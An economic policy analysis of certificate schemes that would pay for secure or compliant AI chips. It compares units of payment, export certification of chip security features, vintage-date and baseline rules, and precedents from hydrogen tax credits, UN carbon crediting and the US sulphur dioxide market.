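Serial numbers and purchase records are the cheapest evidence and have existed for decades, but they record only the sale, and chips can move afterwards. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* describes Nvidia hardware that Bloomberg found in a Shanghai data centre. The server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had shipped the machines to a customer in Malaysia. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. CNAS (2025), a US think tank, suggests requiring companies to notify the US government of every export, re-export and change of owner. This would make the records more complete, but a dishonest owner could still fail to report a sale.

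Site inspection is the most mature method and the only one that covers locks, staff and procedures, but sites can prepare for visits they expect. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill allows "periodic" audits, which lets a site move incriminating equipment out before the auditors arrive. An applicant for certificates would instead be tempted to borrow compliant chips for the day. Surprise visits and signed measurements between visits would make both harder.

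### What one certificate should count

Chips are the simplest thing to certify because each has a serial number, and converting them to H100-equivalents adjusts for differences in speed. With one certificate per chip per year, though, a holder could receive one for a chip that sat in storage all year, or for a chip that was counted in January and sold in February.

Certifying whole sites fits how auditors work, because walls, guards and procedures protect every chip in a building. But the operator draws the site's boundary, so it could get a building with 1,000 chips certified and then put 9,000 more in a new hall with weaker controls. If payment followed the site's total capacity, the operator would be paid for all 10,000 chips as if the new hall met the certified standard.

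Certificates issued per chip-hour reward owners for meeting a condition all year, but they also reward keeping obsolete hardware plugged in. Suppose an idle chip draws 0.1 kilowatts and electricity costs $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, so leaving it on costs $0.008 an hour. At the earlier example's price of $0.10 per H100-equivalent hour, a chip with a fifth of an H100's speed earns $0.02 an hour, so its owner profits by leaving it on and idle. Requiring a minimum level of use would prevent this, but the owner could run pointless jobs to meet the requirement. The interval between checks also matters, because with monthly checks, passing one supports about 730 hours of claims.

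A workload certificate would cover one job, such as a training run with a verified report. This unit most closely matches what many safety advocates care about, but it is also the easiest to game because the developer decides what counts as a job. A developer can split one run into several, or run the jobs it is willing to show on monitored chips and the rest elsewhere. Baker and colleagues therefore treat verification as a two-part problem, in which checkers must both check declared work and show that known data centres did nothing undeclared and that nobody has a hidden data centre. They also warn that a developer could design code and data to fool a checker who re-runs only parts of a job.

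For most conditions, the chip-hour is probably the best thing to pay for if the registry ties each hour to a serial number and a certified site. The holder then has to keep the chip compliant all year, and auditors can still inspect building by building.

### Who should receive the payment

The payment should reach whoever decides whether the chip will meet the condition. The owner decides location and place of manufacture by choosing what to buy and where to install it. The data-centre operator decides site security. Workload reports depend mostly on the AI developer, who knows what it is running and may want to keep that private. One chip can involve all three, for example when a finance company owns it, a neocloud runs it and a developer rents it.

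If the certificate money goes to someone other than the developer, that party has to pass it on for the developer to benefit. At Sarı's median rental price of $1.60 an hour, renting a chip all year costs a developer $14,016, so a certificate worth $876 a year would cut the rent by about 6% if passed on in full. That amount might persuade an operator to install monitoring software, but a developer is unlikely to let outsiders verify its training runs for a 6% discount.

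Neither the owner nor the operator decides on features inside the chip. Nvidia first described Fleet Intelligence as an "opt-in, customer-installed service", and a certificate might then have persuaded some neoclouds to adopt it. Nvidia will now require it of neoclouds outside the US, so paying them would change little. Whether to pay for duties like this is a question for the additionality test. However, Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has given no start date and hasn't said what happens to operators that decline. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* also found no stated penalties.

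Applicants shouldn't control the evidence used to judge their applications. CSET recommends making a single body responsible for tracking where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner, and having a certified third party run the servers that check its location. A certificate scheme could do the same. The right to earn certificates would pass to each new owner, but the registry would keep the chip's record. Where eligibility depends on who owns the chips or who the customers are, the operator would also have to sign the application, since only it knows who is renting the chips.

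### Easier export as a reward for better hardware

Burga's "High Security" certification is the most detailed eligibility test proposed for AI chips. The reward for certification is market access rather than money. Under the US export rules of January 2025, a firm in a partly restricted country could receive up to 1,700 H100-equivalents a year, worth about $42.5 million, without a licence. Burga would lower the limit to 200 in less trusted countries but keep it at 1,700 for chips certified by the export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

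The chip company applies once for each model, and approval covers every identical chip. It has to show that the model meets at least one of two requirements:

- From 60 days after the rule, the exporter and BIS can check regularly, for instance every month, that the chip has not gone to a forbidden country.
- From ten months after the rule, the chip becomes much less useful for activities such as training powerful models, especially in a forbidden country. It might, for example, need a licence that the exporter can revoke.

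The features must resist tampering or reveal it, and bypassing them must be expensive, for example because a smuggler has to pay for the bypass again on every chip. The company must prove that its design meets these requirements, and might hire outside attackers to test it. The company must also report any successful tampering. BIS can then revoke the certificate, though this wouldn't bring back chips already abroad.

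The chip company both applies for certification and controls the chip's design. The reward is large, since at Burga's prices certification lets a company sell each such customer up to 1,500 more chips a year, worth $37.5 million. The maker of a chip model that already passed would get a windfall, though not in cash, because the model would keep the old limit without any change to its design. Burga presents this as low-risk because, even if the security features turned out to be useless, exports would be no freer than before.

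Lowering the limit would add little to a smuggler's costs. Suppose a smuggler wants 10,200 chips, worth $255 million. It would need six shell companies if each could buy up to 1,700 chips, and 51 if the limit were 200. If each company costs $5,000 to set up, the total rises from $30,000 to $255,000, which is 0.1% of the value of the chips. The main difficulty would be hiding 51 buyers and their orders from BIS.

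Burga prefers a reward to a general requirement because many security features aren't ready, and a requirement could force companies to install ones that don't work well. The precedent is a 2016 exemption that freed sensitive data from export rules if companies encrypted it to a high standard. All the major US cloud companies now offer encryption at that standard, but they had other reasons to do so, so this is weak evidence that the exemption was the cause. If the Chip Security Act passes, location checks on exported chips will become mandatory, and a reward could influence only the features that limit a chip's use. The bill couldn't require those, because a clause quoted in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* rules out compelling any "kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

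### One high threshold or several grades

A High Security chip either passes or fails. People in the markets for green steel, fuel and cement have argued for years about whether certificates should also be pass-or-fail. In *The role of environmental attribute certificates for corporate climate strategies*, Day, Hans and colleagues (2024) sort the certificates into three kinds: those for nearly emission-free production, those for technology that could become emission-free, and those for small improvements to conventional plants. In their view, only certificates that represent a shift to technology compatible with the 1.5°C climate target are useful. They criticise the steelmaker ArcelorMittal's XCarb certificates, which come from partial emissions cuts at conventional furnaces. They add that some producers pool many such cuts and then sell part of their output as zero-emission steel.

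The same substitution could happen with compute certificates. Suppose a scheme gives a quarter of a certificate for a chip with a location check and a whole certificate for a chip in a fully secured site. The check costs $200 per chip, and full security costs $3,000 per chip. A holder can supply 100 certificates by securing 100 chips for $300,000 or by adding checks to 400 chips for $80,000. If the certificates are interchangeable, buyers will choose the cheaper ones and nobody will pay for full security.

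Partial security measures also don't add up the way carbon cuts do. A 10% cut at ten steel plants keeps as much carbon out of the air as closing one of them, but ten data centres that each have a tenth of the necessary controls may all be open to the same thief. This is a strong argument for thresholds when the aim is to protect model weights. The argument is weaker for location checks, because checking many chips imperfectly still raises the risk for smugglers.

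A high threshold also has drawbacks. One draft standard admits some certificates only if they represent a cut of at least 60% against conventional technology. Day and colleagues think this would probably exclude marginal improvements, but that a single figure may be too arbitrary to bring about the right change in each industry. In compute, a threshold that required tamper protection inside the chip would exclude every chip installed today. Holders of those chips would earn no certificates for improving site security or turning on confidential computing.

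The better compromise is probably a few separate certificates, each with its own pass mark, that buyers can't exchange for one another. One might cover location checks and another the protection of model weights against a specified kind of attacker. Day and colleagues doubt that anyone could oversee a different set of types and rules for every product, so the number should stay small.

The easier certificates also need an end date. Under the same draft standard, companies can't buy certificates from outside their own supply chains once a technology reaches 5% of its market. Day and colleagues find this reasonable in theory, but ask whether the 5% should be measured by annual sales or by everything in use. The choice would matter for location checks because, if Nvidia enforces its new requirement, chips with the checks could pass 5% of sales while still well under 5% of installed capacity.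 A rule based on sales would then close the certificate before most owners of installed chips had updated them.

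## Eligibility rules for new capacity

The simplest way to stop paying holders who complied before a scheme began is to refuse certificates to capacity that already existed. The administrator then needs only a date and doesn't have to judge motives. Electricity and hydrogen programmes use four versions of this rule. A fixed vintage date excludes capacity that started before it. A window counts back from the day the certificate buyer's own plant started, so the cut-off varies by buyer. An age limit excludes plants above a set age. An expansion rule admits an old plant, but only for the capacity it has added.

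These rules exclude most power plants but would exclude a much smaller share of AI chips, because most of the world's AI computing capacity is less than two years old.

### Section 45V's window

The most detailed precedent is section 45V of the US tax code, a tax credit for clean hydrogen. A producer can make hydrogen by running electricity through water, and the credit grows as the emissions from production fall. For a plant on a shared grid, those emissions depend on which generators supply it. The Treasury's final rules (Federal Register, 2025) let a producer treat its power as coming from a particular clean generator if it buys and cancels one certificate per megawatt-hour. The certificates must represent new supply, a requirement called "incrementality". Separate conditions cover the region of generation and, from 2030, the hour.

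A generator counts as new if it began commercial operations no more than 36 months before the hydrogen plant entered service. A hydrogen plant that opens in July 2028 can use a wind farm that opened in July 2025 or later, including one that opens in 2031. Each hydrogen plant has its own cutoff date, which never changes. For an old gas plant that adds carbon capture, the date of the capture equipment replaces the plant's original start date.

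Old plants that expand can earn certificates for part of their output. In the Treasury's example, a plant goes from 10 to 12 megawatts and then generates 40,000 megawatt-hours in a year. The new capacity is 2/12 of the total, so one sixth of each hour's generation qualifies, or 6,667 megawatt-hours for the year. The formula ignores what the plant generated before. If the plant had generated 35,000 megawatt-hours a year before expanding, its output would have risen by 5,000, but it would still earn certificates for 6,667.

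A plant that stopped operating and later restarts can count all its capacity as new if it spent at least a calendar year without federal permission to run, it holds a licence that allows the restart, and its owner did not close it in order to qualify.

### Exceptions for existing plants

The Treasury also admits some plants of any age, including nuclear reactors that might otherwise close. EnergyTech's *Treasury Department, IRS Release Final Rules on IRA Tax Credit* explains that if hydrogen demand keeps a reactor open, the demand hasn't caused extra emissions. The reactor must have earned less than 4.375 cents per kilowatt-hour in any two years from 2017 to 2021. It must also have a direct connection to the hydrogen plant or a contract of at least ten years that manages its revenue risk. Only 200 megawatt-hours count for each hour a reactor runs, a fifth of the output of a 1,000-megawatt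 unit.

The revenue test uses years that had already ended, so owners can't change their results to pass. But a reactor that earned little in 2017 and 2018 may have no plans to close in 2028. The limit of 200 megawatt-hours reduces the effect of such mistakes without asking officials to predict what each owner would do.

A similar case could arise in compute, such as a secure data centre that would drop its controls after losing its main security-conscious customer. Past revenue would be a poor test because few AI data centres have five years of accounts.

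The other main exception applies when the generator and the hydrogen plant are both in states with a target of fully clean electricity by 2050 or earlier and a binding cap on emissions from power. Allowances at state auctions must generally sell for at least $25 a tonne, and exceeding the cap must cost at least $90 a tonne. New demand for electricity then shouldn't raise the emissions under the cap, whatever the age of the generator. A country that capped its insecure chips could make the same argument for making old secure chips eligible, because the customers whom certificate buyers displaced couldn't all move to insecure capacity.

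### Age limits

The EU sets a three-year limit for the clean electricity used to make some green products, while voluntary programmes tend to allow longer. The 24/7 Carbon-Free Coalition's *24/7 Carbon-Free Electricity technical criteria and appendices* (2025), a rulebook for companies that want carbon-free power in every hour, allows projects up to fifteen years after they opened or were rebuilt with new equipment. The rulebook measures age on 1 January of the claim year, so a claim for 2025 can use a project from January 2010, which is nearly sixteen years old by the end of the year.

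The limit has large exemptions. A company can always count power from its own plants, and a company that signed a long-term contract as a project's first customer can keep counting that power when the contract is extended. In a market where half the electricity is carbon-free, a company can also meet half its consumption from plants of any age. It can exempt another 15% of its worldwide consumption. The coalition asks companies to phase out the 15% exemption and, until then, to use it for old plants most likely to close early.

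The first-customer exemption fits additionality better than the age limit does, since the first customer's long contract may have helped get the project built. A compute scheme could copy the exemption by letting a customer whose lease financed a secure cluster keep claiming that cluster after it passes the age limit.

### Duty-free chips for new factories

The rule closest to a provenance certificate for AI chips comes from trade policy. In January 2026 the US and Taiwan agreed on how future US tariffs would treat Taiwanese chip makers. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, a company building a US chip factory could import up to 2.5 times its planned capacity duty-free during an approved construction period, and would pay a reduced rate on anything above that. The ratio for finished factories is 1.5, according to Fox Business' *US, Taiwan come to $250B 'America First' tariff deal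 over semiconductors*.

Under these two ratios, a company planning to make 100,000 units a year can import 250,000 duty-free during construction. Once the factory runs at full capacity, the company can import 150,000 duty-free and make 100,000 in the US, so its duty-free supply stays at 250,000. It therefore has little reason to delay opening the factory, but it has a reason to exaggerate the planned capacity during construction.

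The arrangement rewards new capacity, but some of that capacity would have been built anyway. The Decoder reports that TSMC, which makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, had already committed $165 billion to US factories and had begun volume production in Arizona in late 2025. If the quotas cover those factories, part of the benefit is a windfall. Bernstein analyst Mark Li estimates that all of TSMC's exports from Taiwan would be duty-free once 40% of its capacity was in the US. This follows from the ratio for finished factories, because 1.5 times 40% is 60%, the share of capacity TSMC would have elsewhere.

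The exemption may also be transferable. TechSpot's *Trump administration consider linking chip tariff exemptions to TSMC's US investment expansion* describes a plan, not yet approved by the president, that would let TSMC pass exemptions to its US customers. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. government plans tariff exemptions for TSMC* names Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta as likely recipients. As with a tradable certificate, a manufacturer would earn the benefit by building in a preferred country and could then transfer it to the companies that buy its chips.

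NTD's *US Cuts Tariffs on Select Taiwan Goods, but Chip Question Remains Open* reports that the two governments still had to negotiate each company's quota. The exemption has no value until the US collects the chip tariffs, and Taiwan's vice premier said on 28 May 2026 that the US had no timetable for them, according to Reuters.

### Most AI capacity is already new

Whether an age rule excludes much depends on how fast the industry grows. If total capacity grows g-fold each year and nobody scraps any chips, the share under n years old is

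1 − 1/gⁿ

At 2.5-fold growth, 60% of capacity is under a year old and 84% is under two years old, with no certificate payments at all.

Recent growth is close to that rate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Total capacity, counting every chip sold to date, grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. The estimate depends on the period and on what the scheme counts. The table's columns for longer periods assume that each rate stayed constant throughout.

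| Measure | Growth per year | Under 1 year old | Under 2 years | Under 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| Total capacity, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 2.6× | 62% | 85% | 94% |
| Total capacity, during 2025 | 3× | 67% | 89% | 96% |
| Total capacity, average since 2022 | 3.3× | 70% | 91% | 97% |
| Capacity for AI agents, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 4.6× | 78% | 95% | 99% |

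The 3.3-fold average comes from Epoch AI's *AI chip production*. The last row uses an index of how many agent requests a chip can serve at once, which also accounts for memory and connections between chips. A Russian report on the index, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), says Epoch AI expects this growth to slow, because the move to Nvidia's Blackwell chips brought an unusually large jump.

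Slower growth would make the rules stricter, but at 1.5-fold a year a third of capacity would still be under a year old. Scrapping old chips makes the rules less strict. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* doesn't subtract retired chips, so the capacity in service is somewhat younger than the table suggests.

A fifteen-year age limit would exclude practically no AI chips. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, Section 45V's three-year window would exclude about 6% of it for a buyer starting today, and about 1% for a buyer that started two years ago, whose cut-off is now five years back. A fixed vintage date would also exclude a smaller share each year, and after three years 94% of capacity would be newer than the date. A one-year age limit would keep excluding 40%, but each chip would earn certificates for only one year.

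### New capacity that would have come anyway

Even a rule that excluded every old chip would not establish whether the payment caused the new ones. In *Greenhouse Gases Resulting from Grid-Connected Electricity Demand*, Dunkle Werner and Levinson (2025) criticize some research on clean power for treating "new" and "additional" as synonyms. Assuming that new plants are additional leads these studies to find that buying power from them causes no emissions.

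One test of whether buying power from new plants adds clean generation uses a US government laboratory's forecast of the power grid. In the forecast, clean plants less than two years old supply 7.2% of US electricity in 2030 without any crediting scheme. Extra demand that buyers matched to such plants, in the same region and hour, would still cause 69% to 100% of the emissions of ordinary demand. The rules start to matter when buyers want more qualifying power than developers would have built anyway. Buyers must then use less electricity or pay enough to get more plants built.

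Compute would reach that point much later. At 2.5-fold growth, a scheme would need an eligibility window of about one month to admit only 7.2% of the world's capacity, even if every chip complied.

A hypothetical example shows how much money a vintage date saves. Suppose a scheme starts with 10 million H100-equivalents, 40% of which already comply. Of the chips added over the next year, 40% would comply without payment and 50% would comply with it. Each certified chip earns $876 a year, as in the earlier example, and payment does not bring any existing non-compliant chips into compliance.

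| | Capacity grows 2.5-fold | Capacity grows 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chips that comply | 4 million | 4 million |
| New chips that comply | 7.5 million | 250,000 |
| New chips that comply because of the payment | 1.5 million | 50,000 |
| Cost per additional chip-year, all chips eligible | $6,716 | $74,460 |
| Cost per additional chip-year, only new chips eligible | $4,380 | $4,380 |

Excluding old capacity cuts the cost by 94% in the slow industry but by only 35% in the fast one, because most of the windfall there already goes to new chips. In both industries, four fifths of the payments to new chips are windfalls, and no vintage date can remove them. The rule is still worth having, because it costs almost nothing to run and saves a third of the money even in the fast industry, but it can't be the scheme's main test.

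### Which date counts

A power plant has a fairly clear opening date. A chip has at least four dates that a scheme could use.

| Date | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Purchase contract | The buyer can cancel and sign again |
| Delivery | Shipping and customs records | The chip may sit in a box or go to another site |
| Installation | Site inspection | The operator chooses when to finish |
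| First use | Signed measurement from the chip | The operator chooses when to switch it on |

Basing the vintage date on first use instead of sale could affect billions of dollars in certificate income. Companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million of them were running, assuming that chips take three months to go from delivery to use. If chips take six months, only about 12 million were running. A vintage date of 1 January 2026 based on first use would treat at least 4 million H100-equivalents as new although their makers had already sold them. If all of them met the certified condition, they would earn $3.5 billion a year at $876 each. The delay also varies by company. The cloud provider CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year.

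The order date is closest to the decision that the payment should influence. When hydrogen producers asked to fix the version of the government's emissions model at their final investment decision, the Treasury refused because tax law has no settled definition of that moment. It chose the start of construction instead. A chip order does come with a dated contract, but a contract covering several years of deliveries would need its own rule.

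The safest rule would probably require that the operator order the chip after the government announced the scheme and that the chip's first signed measurement come after the scheme began. An operator could still cancel an old order and place a new one, but while chips are scarce it would risk losing its place in the queue.

A third option, based on Section 45V's treatment of carbon capture, is to use the date of the upgrade that made the chip comply. An old data centre could then qualify after improving its security, but the scheme would need a baseline for what that data centre would have done anyway.

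### New chips in old buildings

Operators often put new chips in existing data centres. Suppose one replaces 10,000 H100s with 10,000 chips that are each 2.5 times as fast. If the vintage date applies to the building, none of the new capacity qualifies. If it applies to the chips, all 25,000 H100-equivalents qualify. Section 45V's formula for expansions would admit only the increase of 15,000 H100-equivalents, or 60% of the new capacity. The difference between the last two rules is worth $8.76 million a year.

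If an operator replaces 10,000 chips at a site with 25,000 new ones, capacity grows by 15,000 chips if the old ones are scrapped and by 25,000 if they move to another site. The registry should track each chip by serial number, so that an H100 from 2023 doesn't count as new when it moves into a building from 2028. If the scheme issues certificates only for expansion, it should measure the operator's whole fleet. Otherwise an operator could shrink one site, expand another and collect certificates for the second.

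How much of a hardware upgrade counts as new capacity depends on the unit. In Epoch AI's agent index, Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of its older H200, so if an operator replaced its H200s one for one, seven eighths of the new chips' capacity would count as expansion. The gain in peak computing speed is much smaller. When Epoch AI tested the index on a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted output. A scheme should fix its unit before operators apply, or they will argue for whichever unit makes their expansion look largest.

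Restarting old chips to qualify as new capacity is less of a worry. If an operator had to leave a chip off for a year first, as section 45V requires of power plants, it would lose a year's rent. At Sarı's median price, it would take sixteen years of certificates to recover that rent.

### Advance notice

When a government announces a future vintage date, operators whose chips are almost ready have a reason to wait until then to start using them. An idle chip loses $38.40 a day in rent at the same median price. If certificates pay $876 a year for three years, or $2,628 in total, an operator would gain by waiting up to 68 days. This limit could be longer if idling also saved electricity, and shorter if a customer had a contract for the capacity.

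At 2.5-fold annual growth, the chips that enter service in the last 68 days before the start date make up about 16% of all capacity on that date. If all of them could qualify by waiting, operators might keep a sixth of the world's AI capacity switched off for several weeks before a scheme meant to increase secure compute began. If eligibility depended on the date a chip first complied, operators who had planned to improve security in new buildings would have the same reason to wait.

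Setting the vintage date at or before the announcement removes the reason to wait. There is some precedent in section 45V, whose final rules on certificates appeared in January 2025 but apply to tax years that began after 26 December 2023. An earlier date costs more money because it lets in chips that operators had already ordered, though checking the order date as well would keep most of them out. Operators who expected the scheme might still delay their orders before any announcement, but with chips in short supply, other buyers would probably take their place, so total capacity would hardly fall.

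Closing dates encourage operators to install chips sooner. If a scheme accepted only chips that entered service by the end of 2028, operators would hurry to meet the deadline. Some would buy chips they would otherwise have bought in 2029, and the registry would record these as new capacity even though the certificate payment had only brought the purchase forward by a few months. An expected tariff on chips creates a similar rush, because companies have a reason to import them before it starts.

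## Baselines for existing capacity that is converted

If a scheme counts capacity from the date of its security upgrade, old data centres can earn certificates, but so can operators who were going to upgrade anyway. The usual answer is a baseline, which is the number of compliant chips that the scheme assumes an operator would have had without payment. The operator earns certificates only for the excess:

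certified chips = compliant chips − baseline (or zero, if the baseline is larger)

Every scheme needs a rule for producing the baseline.

### Four kinds of baseline

Suppose an operator runs N chips this year. In a reference year before the scheme began, it ran N₀ chips, of which C₀ complied, so its compliant share was s₀ = C₀/N₀.

A historical baseline is based on the operator's own past. It holds constant either the number of compliant chips (B = C₀) or their share (B = s₀ × N). A benchmark baseline instead uses the compliance rate b of comparable operators (B = b × N). A projected baseline extends a trend. If the operator's share was rising by g a year before the scheme, then t years after the reference year B = (s₀ + g × t) × N. A periodically updated baseline uses reference data that is replaced at set intervals. The simplest version uses the operator's own share at the last reset, s_r,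 so B = s_r × N.

Suppose an operator grows from 100,000 to 250,000 H100s in a year, about as fast as the whole industry, while the share of its chips that comply rises from 30% to 60%. It then has 150,000 compliant chips. Its compliant share had previously been rising by 10 percentage points a year, and the share at comparable operators is 50%.

| Baseline | Baseline chips | Certified chips | Annual payment at $876 | Assumed conduct without payment |
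|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical, fixed number | 30,000 | 120,000 | $105.1 million | Secures no more chips, however fast it grows |
| Historical, fixed share | 75,000 | 75,000 | $65.7 million | Secures 30% of whatever it runs |
| Projected | 100,000 | 50,000 | $43.8 million | Keeps improving at its old pace |
| Benchmark | 125,000 | 25,000 | $21.9 million | Matches its peers |
| Updated, after a reset to this year's share | 150,000 | 0 | $0 | Stays at 60% |

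A baseline set at a fixed number of secured chips is the least plausible, because an operator that secured 30% of its first 100,000 chips would probably have secured some of the next 150,000 anyway. A fixed share is a more reasonable default, though it doesn't account for an operator whose customers had already begun to demand better security. A projected trend does, but it relies on very few years of data, and a baseline that rises from 30% by 10 points a year reaches 100% after seven years, when nobody can earn certificates.

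Most of the disagreement in the table comes from fleet growth. The fleet totals don't show how many old chips the operator converted. If 120,000 of the new chips comply, it may have converted none, and if 50,000 comply, it must have converted 70,000. A registry that tracks serial numbers can separate new chips from old, so that the vintage rule covers the new chips and the baseline covers only the original 100,000. Both historical baselines are then 30,000, the projection is 40,000 and the benchmark is 50,000. If 60,000 of the old chips now comply, the operator earns certificates for between 10,000 and 30,000 of them, a much narrower range than 25,000 to 120,000.

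### What the baseline does to the next decision

The choice of baseline also changes what an operator earns from buying a new chip. Once the operator is above the baseline, converting an old chip earns a full certificate under either historical rule or the benchmark. If the baseline is a fixed number, a new compliant chip also earns a full certificate and a new non-compliant one earns nothing. If it is a fixed share of 30%, each new chip raises the baseline by 0.3, so a compliant chip earns only 0.7 of a certificate ($613 a year) and a non-compliant one costs the operator 0.3 of a certificate ($263). The difference is still $876, so the operator has the same reason to choose the compliant chip but gets a smaller subsidy for growing. The baseline changes with the operator's size, like the free allocation in Bornstein and Bedi's formula, but here growth reduces the benefit.

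The benchmark works badly for operators that start far below it. With a benchmark of 50%, an operator with 250,000 chips, of which 30% comply, must convert 50,000 before it earns its first certificate. If it converts 75,000 and reaches 60%, it receives $21.9 million a year, which covers the cost only if each conversion costs less than $292 a year. At $500 a year each, it would lose money by stopping at 60%, although it could make a profit by converting all 175,000 remaining chips. Few operators can do that. The small payment in the table's benchmark row may therefore look economical but lead to very few conversions. Meanwhile, a rival of the same size that was already at 70% would collect $43.8 million a year without converting any chips.

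Frequent baseline updates weaken every operator's incentive to convert. If an operator's own share becomes its baseline the next year, a conversion earns $876 once, too little to justify a $1,500 upgrade. Frequent updates also reward operators for letting their share fall and then raising it again. An operator that alternates between 30% and 60% earns $65.7 million every second year, while one that reaches 60% and stays there earns it once.

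### The UN's five steps

The UN's climate body, the UNFCCC, has tried to combine several of these approaches in its rules for Article 6.4, the carbon-crediting market created by the Paris Agreement. Its *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies*, which took effect on 16 May 2025, sets out five steps for the people who write methodologies, the rule books for each type of project.

1. Choose an approach. The writer can use the best available technology that is economically feasible, an ambitious benchmark, or the site's actual or historical emissions. The last of these is for cases where data on similar sites are scarce.
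2. Calculate the baseline. A benchmark is the average of the best performers, which can make up at most the top 20% of output. A historical baseline can come from the site's own records, a control group, a model or default figures. If the project replaces equipment that still works, its historical baseline expires when that equipment would have worn out.
3. Adjust the baseline downwards. For a historical baseline, the first year's deduction is the larger of two amounts: the uncertainty in the estimate, measured to the bottom of a 95% range, or 10% of the expected cut in emissions. The other approaches start with no deduction. After that, the deduction grows each year by at least 1% of the first year's baseline emissions, though the UN supervisors can exempt projects that use a benchmark or best available technology.
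4. Estimate business as usual. Where several scenarios are plausible, the writer must take the most conservative. The estimate has to include policies already in force or scheduled, and it must treat every legal requirement as enforced. It is then subject to the same kind of deduction as in step 3.
5. Compare the results. Before the project starts, its operator checks that the adjusted baseline is below business as usual in every year, and goes back to step 3 if it isn't. Once the project is running, the operator repeats the comparison each year and uses the lower figure.

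Suppose a factory emits 100,000 tonnes a year, with an uncertainty of 5%, and a project is expected to cut this to 40,000. The uncertainty rule gives a baseline of 95,000, and the 10% rule gives 94,000 (100,000 minus a tenth of the 60,000 reduction). The lower figure applies, so the factory earns 54,000 credits in the first year. By the third year, the minimum annual increases in the deduction lower the baseline to about 92,000. If the yearly check then finds that the factory would have emitted only 80,000 tonnes anyway, business as usual after the deduction is 76,000, and the factory earns 36,000 credits instead of 52,000.

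The official announcement, published by Scoop as *Key Rules Agreed For Credible Climate Project Crediting Under UN Carbon Market*, illustrated the first deduction with a baseline 10% below business as usual, which would be 90,000 tonnes for this factory. The standard's minimum deduction is smaller because it is 10% of the expected cut, not 10% of the whole baseline.

Non-compliant chips are the natural counterpart of emissions in a compute scheme. If the growing operator's compliant share stayed at 30% without payment, it would have 175,000 non-compliant chips. It actually has 100,000, which is 75,000 fewer. After a 10% deduction, it would earn certificates for 67,500 chips. The deduction would then grow each year by at least 1% of the 175,000, or 1,750 chips. But if the operator's compliant share would have risen by 10 points a year without the scheme, its baseline for compliant chips ought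 to rise by 25,000 a year. A 1% step suits steel plants better than AI data centres, so a compute scheme would have to rely much more on the yearly check.

The top-20% benchmark also works poorly for a yes-or-no condition. If specialist clouds holding a fifth of the world's capacity complied fully, the benchmark would be 100% and nobody could earn a certificate. Five companies own about 71% of AI compute, so the top fifth might also be only one or two of them, and either could lower everyone's baseline, including its own, by complying less. An average for all comparable operators, with a limit on any one company's weight, would be safer.

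For new plants, UN rules allow a business-as-usual baseline set from the average of capacity installed in the past three years. In an industry that replaces equipment slowly, that window captures only modern practice. In AI, chips under three years old make up about 94% of the total, so the window would have to be a year or less to have the same effect.

The UNFCCC encourages standardised baselines because applicants who choose their own assumptions may choose favourable ones. A draft second version of the rules would extend them to programmes that group many projects, and would let the programme set one business-as-usual scenario for all of them. Small data-centre operators could benefit from a similar programme, since few could afford to prepare their own baselines.

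### Power plants that joined the sulphur market early

Even a baseline that is right on average can fail if operators choose whether to join. The best-documented case is the US sulphur dioxide programme of the 1990s. Its first phase, from 1995 to 1999, covered the 263 dirtiest large generating units and required one tradable allowance for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted. A second phase would cover nearly all the others from 2000. Before then, a "substitution" provision let owners enter cleaner units early and make cheap cuts there instead of expensive ones at the dirty units.

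The allowances given to a unit that joined early served as its baseline. The regulator calculated them by multiplying the unit's average fuel use in 1985–87 by an emission rate. At first, this rate was the lower of the unit's actual and permitted rates in 1985. Environmental groups objected that this would give out unneeded allowances. The final rule added two more rates and used the lowest of the four. The added rates were the higher of the unit's actual rates in 1989 and 1990, and the strictest limit already set for 1995–99.

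Montero (1999), in *Voluntary Compliance with Market-Based Environmental Policy*, studied what happened in the first year. In the working-paper version, 182 of 620 eligible units had joined, and their emissions had been moving in the opposite direction from everyone else's:

| Emissions, thousand tons | 1985 | 1990 | 1993 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 182 units that joined | 1,377 | 1,272 | 973 | 853 |
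| 438 units that stayed out | 2,104 | 2,386 | 2,505 | 2,884 |

Much of the decline in the joiners' emissions came before the provision could have affected them. Rail freight had become cheaper, which let power plants in the Midwest switch to low-sulphur coal from Wyoming. Montero compared emission rates in 1993 and 1995, allowing for each unit's distance from the Wyoming coalfield, state laws and other characteristics. He estimated that the joiners would have emitted about 1,079,000 tons in 1995 without the provision. They received 1,329,000 allowances, so about 250,000 were a windfall. They also made real cuts of about 226,000 tons, though the estimate ranges from 74,000 to 378,000.

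The windfall was a strong reason to join. In Montero's model, an otherwise average unit had a 32% chance of joining. If its surplus of allowances was one standard deviation higher, the chance rose to 84%. A similar increase in its 1993 emission rate, a rough sign that it could make cuts cheaply, raised the chance to 70%. Some units joined to get a permanent exemption from stricter limits on nitrogen oxides, and Montero expected many of these to leave after one year.

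Montero estimated that making cuts at cheaper units saved $16.7 million. The surplus allowances saved companies another $32.3 million by letting them avoid cuts elsewhere, but at $300 a ton the extra pollution would do about $51 million of harm in today's money. The net loss was about $2 million, with a range from a $25 million loss to a $21 million gain. Under the Environmental Protection Agency's much higher estimate of the harm, the loss was hundreds of millions of dollars. He attributes much of the loss to the unexpected coal switch and argues for designing voluntary entry carefully rather than abandoning it.

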